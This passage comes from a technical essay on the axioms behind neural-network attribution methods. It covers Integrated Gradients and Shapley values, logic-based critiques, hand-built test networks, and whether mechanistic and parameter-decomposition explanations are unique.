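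Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. The gradient becomes informative when the model's slopes and curvature are small. A developer could therefore disclose that a model is smooth, or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region instead of at one point. Günther and colleagues doubt that without such additions current methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

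Their conclusion depends heavily on the class of models the reader starts with. An explanation that reveals nothing about an arbitrary differentiable function may reveal a lot about a network the reader already knows to be smooth. For Integrated Gradients, we can calculate how smooth the network must be. A feature's score divided by the distance the feature moves is its average slope along the path. If that slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the path has length D, then the slope at the input differs from the average by at most L·D/2. With an average slope of 3, D = 1 and L = 4, the slope at the input lies between 1 and 5, so a small increase in the feature must raise the output. With L = 8, it lies between −1 and 7, so a small increase could raise or lower the output.

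### The objection from formal logic

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang (2023) judge Shapley values by a different standard, based on abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and which loses this guarantee if any feature is dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

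These sets also describe how the prediction can change. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of changes that alters the prediction. They then give a classifier with two features, each 0 or 1, for which the Shapley value seems to get the features the wrong way round:

| x1 | x2 | Predicted class |
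|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

At (1, 1) the prediction is class 3. Keeping x1 at 1 guarantees this, and changing x1 always changes the class, so x1 is essential and x2 is irrelevant. The value function averages the class numbers over the values of the absent features, with all combinations equally likely:

v(neither) = 2.5, v(x1) = 3, v(x2) = 3.5, v(both) = 3.

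The essential feature, x1, adds 0.5 when it comes first and subtracts 0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The irrelevant feature, x2, contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is ½ and it receives all of the attribution.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already reported this pattern in Boolean classifiers, whose outputs are yes or no. The example with more than two classes counters the criticism that the problem affects only Boolean classifiers.

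The calculation is correct, but it does not contradict any of Shapley's axioms. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) relies on earlier descriptions of the dummy axiom, in which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. x2 has no influence when x1 is 1, but it is not a dummy, because it changes the output from 0 to 4 when x1 is 0. The average over absent features includes cases where x1 is 0.

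The example also treats class labels as quantities. If the classes are kinds of animal, an average of 2.5 means nothing. If the model instead outputs 1 for class 3 and 0 for any other class, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are ½ for x1 and 0 for x2, which agrees with the logical analysis.

Changing the labels does not fix every case. Marques-Silva and Huang describe a decision tree with four yes-or-no features in which the irrelevant one gets the largest score in absolute size. This can happen with a simple classifier that outputs 1 if x1 is off and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is on, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are off, the output is 0. Having x2, x3 and x4 off is enough to guarantee this, so x1 is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley value of x1 is about 0.17, while the other three get about −0.12 each. The score for x1 is positive because the output can be 1 only when x1 is off, but that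 does not explain why the output is 0 here.

The conflict disappears with a different value function, in which v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it is a dummy in v and gets zero. A relevant feature does so for at least one set and never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so it gets a positive score. In the classifier with four features, v is the unanimity game of x2, x3 and x4, which get ⅓ each. In the truth table, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. Both results are ordinary Shapley values and so satisfy all the axioms. The counterexamples are therefore evidence against using the average output as the value function, not against Shapley's theorem.

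Computing this value function requires proving that the prediction holds for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. A feature counts as relevant even if it matters in only one impossible case, and the scores don't measure how often it matters.

Other logic-based work has moved away from scores. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) look for changes that guarantee a different prediction. Their example model outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both on or if x3 is on. For the input (1, 0, 0), it outputs 0. Turning x3 on guarantees an output of 1 regardless of the other features. Turning x2 on guarantees it only if x1 stays on, so the explanation names x1 as a condition. By the definition above, x1 is irrelevant because the output is 0 whenever x2 and x3 are off, but an applicant who planned to change x2 would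 need to know that x1 must stay on.

Ignatiev and colleagues computed explanations of this kind for tree ensembles and ReLU networks, and found that they generally required no more changes than those from popular methods that return a single altered input. Each of their explanations instead covers a region of inputs, and a solver has proved that the prediction changes throughout that region.

### What an attribution was meant to answer

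Defenders of attribution can reply that both objections concern a question it does not address. Sarpong and Commey distinguish dividing a single prediction into contributions from asking how the prediction would change if someone altered a feature, and they regard confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation. By this account, zero is the right answer for max(x, 1 − x), because the output at the input equals the output at the baseline and there is no difference to divide. The slope at the input belongs to the second question, since it measures how the output would change if x changed slightly.

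This defence is sound within its limits, and it also applies to the zero in the truth table, where the two contributions of x1 cancel. But it removes much of the practical case for the methods. Someone who wants to know how to get a loan, or whether a model responds to a hospital's mark, is asking how changes to the input would affect the output. If attribution does not measure such effects, a lender who offers SHAP scores as advice on how to improve an application is misusing them, even if the calculation is exact.

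A second defence is that worst-case theorems need not describe trained networks. A specificity of zero means that the test fails on some model in the class, and that model may never arise from training. The experiments on eight datasets weaken this defence for recourse and spurious features, because they used networks trained in the ordinary way. Attributions may still do better on smoother networks, or on questions closer to the one they were designed for.

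### Networks with known answers

To test whether an attribution identifies the features that matter relative to a baseline, researchers need a model whose relevant features they already know. A common approach is to train a network on artificial images in which only certain objects determine the label. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that the trained network may not use all of those objects. One network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edge of the image, even though those in the centre were equally informative. An attribution that correctly left out the central objects would have failed the test.

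They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours on a plain background, counts the pixels of each colour and reports which is most common. To recognise a whole number N, it combines ReLUs that switch on above N − 1 and above N, whose difference is 1 only at N. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, together recognise a colour. One version of the network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, similar in scale to a small image classifier.

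Adding or removing any patch pixel changes the output, and all pixels of the same colour have the same effect. The correct attribution therefore covers the patches and nothing else. It should give positive scores to pixels of the colour in question and negative scores to pixels of competing colours.

Zhang and colleagues measured precision, the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, the extent to which the relevant pixels receive attribution. They combined the two in an F1 score and counted 0.5 or more as a pass.

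| Method | Setting | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | black baseline | no |
| Integrated Gradients | true background colour as baseline | yes |
| Occlusion (removal scores) | black baseline | no |
| Occlusion (removal scores) | true background colour as baseline | yes |
| DeepSHAP | signs ignored | yes |
| DeepSHAP | positive or negative scores alone | no |
| LIME | Felzenszwalb segmentation | no |
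| LIME | SAM segmentation | yes |

The true background was a dark grey with a value of 20 in each colour channel, only slightly lighter than black. Using a black baseline instead was enough to make Integrated Gradients fail, mainly because of lower precision. With a black baseline, the background pixels also differ from the baseline, so they can get credit for a change that has nothing to do with the patches. Integrated Gradients satisfies the same axioms with either baseline, and for a photograph nobody knows which baseline is the true one.

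Removal scores violate completeness but also passed with the right baseline, so completeness did not determine which methods passed. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of similar colour opposite signs. It is a fast approximation that works backwards through the network, so exact Shapley values might not share this fault. LIME groups pixels into segments and gives each segment a single score, so its result depended on how well the segments matched the patches.

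A method that fails on one of the hand-built networks cannot be reliable for all networks of that type, but a method that passes may still fail on others. The hand-built networks also differ from trained ones in many ways, and none of them is a transformer, the architecture used in current language models.

The same set-up can be used to check the tests that researchers rely on when they have no correct answer to compare with. Many of these tests change pixels in the order that an attribution ranks them and measure how the output responds. Trained networks can react unpredictably to the unfamiliar images that result, so Zhang and colleagues built a version of their network that behaves erratically when it receives unknown colours. They then calculated the correlation between each test's ranking of the attribution methods and the ranking based on the known relevant pixels, with 1 meaning perfect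 agreement.

| Test | Network without erratic behaviour | Network with erratic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (adds pixels step by step) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removes pixels step by step) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compares summed scores with changes in output) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On the erratic network, the insertion test's ranking of the methods was almost unrelated to their real accuracy. The test in which FullGrad did best may have the same weakness, because it also feeds altered images to a network without retraining it.

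## Implementation invariance: explaining the function or the mechanism

Implementation invariance requires that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues derive this requirement from the definition of attribution as assigning credit for an output to the input features. That definition doesn't involve anything inside the network.

They also give a practical reason. A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so two training runs can end with different weights but the same function. If the scores differed between the runs, a user might look for a difference in behaviour that does not exist.

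### Two equivalent networks

Sundararajan and colleagues use this pair of networks as a counterexample to several older methods:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks subtract the 1 at different points. When x1 is at least 1, this makes no difference. When x1 is below 1, the input to the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0.

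The output rises from 0 at the all-zeros baseline to 1 at the input (3, 1). DeepLIFT works backwards from that change and divides it at each unit in proportion to the changes that reached the unit.

- In f, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, a change of 2, and the output rises by 1. Each unit of change therefore earns ½. x1 contributed a change of 3 and x2 a change of −1, so they score 1.5 and −0.5.
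- In g, the inner ReLU first reduces x1's change from 3 to 2. The value entering the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so each unit of change earns 1, and the scores are 2 and −1.

Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both give 1.5 and −0.5 for either network.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) also passes credit backwards, keeping the total constant from layer to layer and splitting it equally at each multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that LRP's scores for x1·x2·x3 therefore depend on which two features the network multiplies first. The same is true of the layer-by-layer Shapley value.

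Attention layers multiply three matrices, so the same problem could arise in language models. You et al. built two small attention models for handwritten digits that differed only in the order of multiplication, and LRP's scores for the two were not fully correlated. Ordinary transformers apply a softmax between the two multiplications, which fixes their order, so this test does not directly apply to them.

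Gradients avoid the problem because, by the chain rule, multiplying the slopes of successive steps gives the slope of the whole function, wherever we divide it into steps. DeepLIFT and LRP use ratios of finite changes instead. Sundararajan and colleagues give an inequality to show that these ratios do not multiply in the same way, but for a single chain of quantities they do, because the intermediate changes cancel. The problem arises only with at least two inputs, because a finite change can then be divided between them in many ways. A method that divides it again at every layer gets a result that depends on where the layers are.

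### The case for telling the networks apart

Suppose an engineer doubles the weight on the first hidden unit. At (3, 1), the output of f rises from 1 to 4, but the output of g rises only to 3. An explanation that is the same for both networks cannot predict both results.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation's steps should match the network's own. This standard also distinguishes f from g, because the first hidden unit has the value 3 in f and 2 in g. An explanation that gives this value correctly for one network is therefore wrong for the other.

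However, a method can violate implementation invariance without explaining the mechanism. DeepLIFT's scores change from 1.5 and −0.5 to 2 and −1, so the engineer can tell that the networks differ, but not where each one subtracts the 1 or what an edit would do.

A better solution is to keep an invariant method but apply it to parts of the network. If we treat the hidden units as the inputs, with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives them 1.5 and −0.5 in f, and 2 and −1 in g. The attributions differ because the networks have different functions from the hidden layer to the output. The axiom still holds for each part, and the information about the mechanism comes from the choice of parts.

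### A fifth axiom for hidden layers

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a blog post by an AI safety organisation, defends Integrated Gradients for this use. The group wanted to find modules in networks by measuring how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. Its argument has four steps:

1. Attributions between layers should satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity.
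2. By Friedman's theorem, every method that does so is a path method with a monotone path, or a weighted average of such methods.
3. A hidden layer has no preferred coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that the activation vector lies along the first one, the first component should get the full attribution and the others zero.
4. Only the straight line meets this requirement.

The reason for the third step is that the other components are zero in the rotated coordinates, so they cannot have influenced anything. This reasoning is plausible where a layer stores information in directions that involve many neurons. It is less plausible right after a ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and so gives the neurons' axes special status.

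To prove the fourth step, let u be the component along the activation vector and w a component at right angles to it. The post uses a test function that amounts to u·e^(−w²), which shrinks as a path strays from the straight line. If two neurons go from 0 to 1, u rises from 0 to √2 ≈ 1.41, while w starts and ends at 0. The score of w is

A_w = √2 − ∫ e^(−w²) du.

On a monotone path u never decreases, so if the path leaves the straight line, the integral is less than √2 and w gets a positive score. Switching on one neuron and then the other gives w a score of about 0.20. Averaging several paths cannot cancel these scores because none is negative. The argument therefore rules out the Shapley value without assuming a single path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn needed that assumption for their theorem based on symmetry.

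However, the proof relies on a condition the axiom doesn't state, that a path chosen in the neurons' coordinates stays the same when the axes rotate. If we instead recalculate the Shapley value in the rotated coordinates, w equals its baseline and gets zero, while u gets the full 1.41. The Shapley value then satisfies the axiom as worded, as does every other average of monotone paths. The axiom singles out Integrated Gradients only if it also requires the path through activation space to stay the same whichever axes we use.

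The second step fails because, as noted earlier, Friedman's theorem is about cost functions that never decrease, and for networks some looping paths satisfy the same axioms. Loops also undermine the fourth step, because a path that doubles back can give w a score of zero on the test function. Adding non-decreasing positivity repairs both steps for smooth networks. It leaves only averages of monotone paths, and the test function then excludes all but the straight line. But the repair does not fit the third step very well, because whether a function is non-decreasing depends on the choice of axes.

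### Objections to completeness and the baseline

One commenter on the post said that attributions do not need completeness, and saw no reason to care about the network's slope at the baseline, whether the baseline was zero or the average activation. The reply was that unbounded scores hardly count as attributions.

The way the group used the scores seems to strengthen the objection to completeness. The group combined each feature pair's scores on individual inputs into one number for the whole dataset by taking their root mean square, and this average does not satisfy completeness. The group only needed to separate strong interactions from weak ones, and it had found no case in which the average missed an important interaction when the features were well chosen.

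Apollo Research concedes that it has no principled way to choose the baseline. With average activations as the baseline, the scores do not add up properly from layer to layer. For example, suppose an activation is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, and the next layer squares it. The next layer's average is 2, but the square of the average activation is 1. A baseline of zero has a similar problem with sigmoids, which map 0 to ½.

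Another commenter asked whether it would be faster to set features to their baseline values and measure the effect. It would be for a single pair of features, but testing all pairs between two layers of 1,000 features this way takes a million runs of the network, while Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes about 50,000 forward and backward passes. As with the choice of a single path, the practical argument for Integrated Gradients is easier to defend than the uniqueness claim.

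### Are mechanistic explanations unique?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually want to know which algorithm a network runs and where in the network it runs, not just how strong each connection is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation of this kind, which they call its ur-explanation. Adapting an argument from the philosophy of science, they say it would be a miracle if an explanation accurately predicted the activations at every layer without being approximately true. This is a reason to trust successful explanations, but it does not rule out incompatible explanations that are equally successful.

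Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested two strategies. In the first, they looked for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on its own, and then worked out what the circuit's neurons compute. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that implement it.

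| Candidate | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | gives the right output on all validation data | 85 |
| Logic-gate interpretation of a circuit | gates fit the activations of all its neurons | 45,543 |
| Algorithm (two tried) | replacing intermediate values has the same effect in the algorithm and the network | 2 |
| Location for one of these algorithms | same test | 159 |

The same circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It is an AND gate if only 2 counts as "on", and an OR gate if both 1 and 2 do.

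As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for one algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not reduce it significantly further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

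These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. But two different algorithms also passed every test in the same network, so some of the explanations do disagree about what the network computes.

Researchers have found similar ambiguity in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that changing the input statistics while keeping the task the same produced circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of models and found that alternative sufficient groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

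*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying the analysis produced different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. In that case, the researcher's choices affect the resulting claims about the network. Interchangeable circuits would be a fairly mild form of non-uniqueness, since they could all implement one mechanism.

### Can several explanations all be useful?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that explanations do not need to be unique as long as they help people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some variety in interpretations is unavoidable, because an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail. At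 one extreme, a circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. The paper therefore examines when two interpretations are equivalent.

This reply is reasonable when the explanations agree about everything the user plans to do. It is less reassuring if the user wants to remove a dangerous behaviour. If 85 circuits can each produce the behaviour alone, disabling one of them does not show that the behaviour is gone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against assuming that a circuit one has found is the only one. *Position* (2026) asks researchers to state the assumptions behind such claims, such as the assumption that an intervention has not activated a dormant parallel circuit.

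Another response is to add criteria. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit should be consistent across inputs and specific to its task. Circuits made of large components, such as whole layers, were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of circuits made of single neurons.

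Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into rarely active features, do not avoid the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that these features are not a unique decomposition of the network's activity.

### Splitting the parameters

Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the network's weights as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of components. They set three criteria:

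- *Faithfulness*: the components sum to θ.
- *Minimality*: as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- *Simplicity*: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, measured by the number of layers it spans and the rank of its weight matrices.

The method defines faithfulness in terms of the weights, so it cannot satisfy implementation invariance for whole networks. Because f and g have different weights, they cannot have the same decomposition.

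Braun and colleagues think that components meeting all three criteria deserve to be called the network's mechanisms, and their method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines mechanisms as the components that meet these criteria. Arguing that the criteria are sensible, or defining mechanisms by them, does not prove that only one set of components meets them.

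Suppose a layer copies two numbers to the next layer. We can split its weight matrix into one part for each number, or into one part for their sum and one for their difference. Either pair adds up to the full matrix, and every part has rank one. If only one number is non-zero on each input, the first split is more minimal because it needs one part per input instead of two. If both numbers vary freely, both splits need two parts on almost every input, and the criteria don't distinguish between them. Keeping the matrix whole would reduce the number of parts to one, but that part would be less simple. Which decomposition is best under these criteria therefore depends on the data and on how much weight simplicity gets relative to minimality.

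A decomposition can also meet all three criteria and explain nothing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a lookup table with a separate component for each training input, chosen to give the right output on that input. One more component, which is never active, makes the sum correct. Someone could build this table without knowing how the network works.

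They therefore add a fourth criterion, mechanistic faithfulness. The components that matter for an input must give the right output both on their own and when any combination of the other components is switched on. The lookup table fails because switching on the components for other inputs interferes with the output. The criterion also identifies components whose effects cancel. If one adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

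Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a language model with 67 million parameters, searching for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant components. The method found about 10,000 active rank-one pieces, of which about 205 mattered at each position in a text. When they made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. In rival methods, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available. This suggests that the method does not keep splitting mechanisms into narrower ones, although two decompositions with the same number of pieces can contain different pieces.

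The model met the fourth criterion only partly. The KL divergence between the altered and original outputs, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because requiring it could exclude good decompositions over tiny interference from unused parts. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, and they have no principled measure of simplicity. In practice they minimise a weighted sum of five penalties, so the result depends on the weights as well as the criteria.

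### Formal criteria for mechanistic explanations

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use category theory to define formal criteria for explanations. They separate a model's structure, meaning its parts and their connections, from what each part computes. The explanation assigned to a part based on its structure must agree with the one based on its behaviour. It must also let a reader reconstruct what the part computes, within some tolerance. They prefer the shortest explanation that meets these criteria.

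The agreement condition applies implementation invariance to parts. Two parts that compute the same function must get the same explanation, but f and g can get different ones because their parts differ. Applying the axiom at this level seems right for mechanistic work, since it prevents misleading labels without hiding how the parts are connected.

These criteria do not guarantee a unique answer, because the user chooses the tolerance and the length of an explanation includes the effort of relating the parts to human concepts, which depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues also allow a model to be restructured into simpler parts before it is explained. Strictly, the restructured model must preserve what each original part computes, but in practice they require only that its output approximately match that of the whole original network. Under this relaxed condition, a researcher could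 replace f with g and then explain the wrong mechanism.
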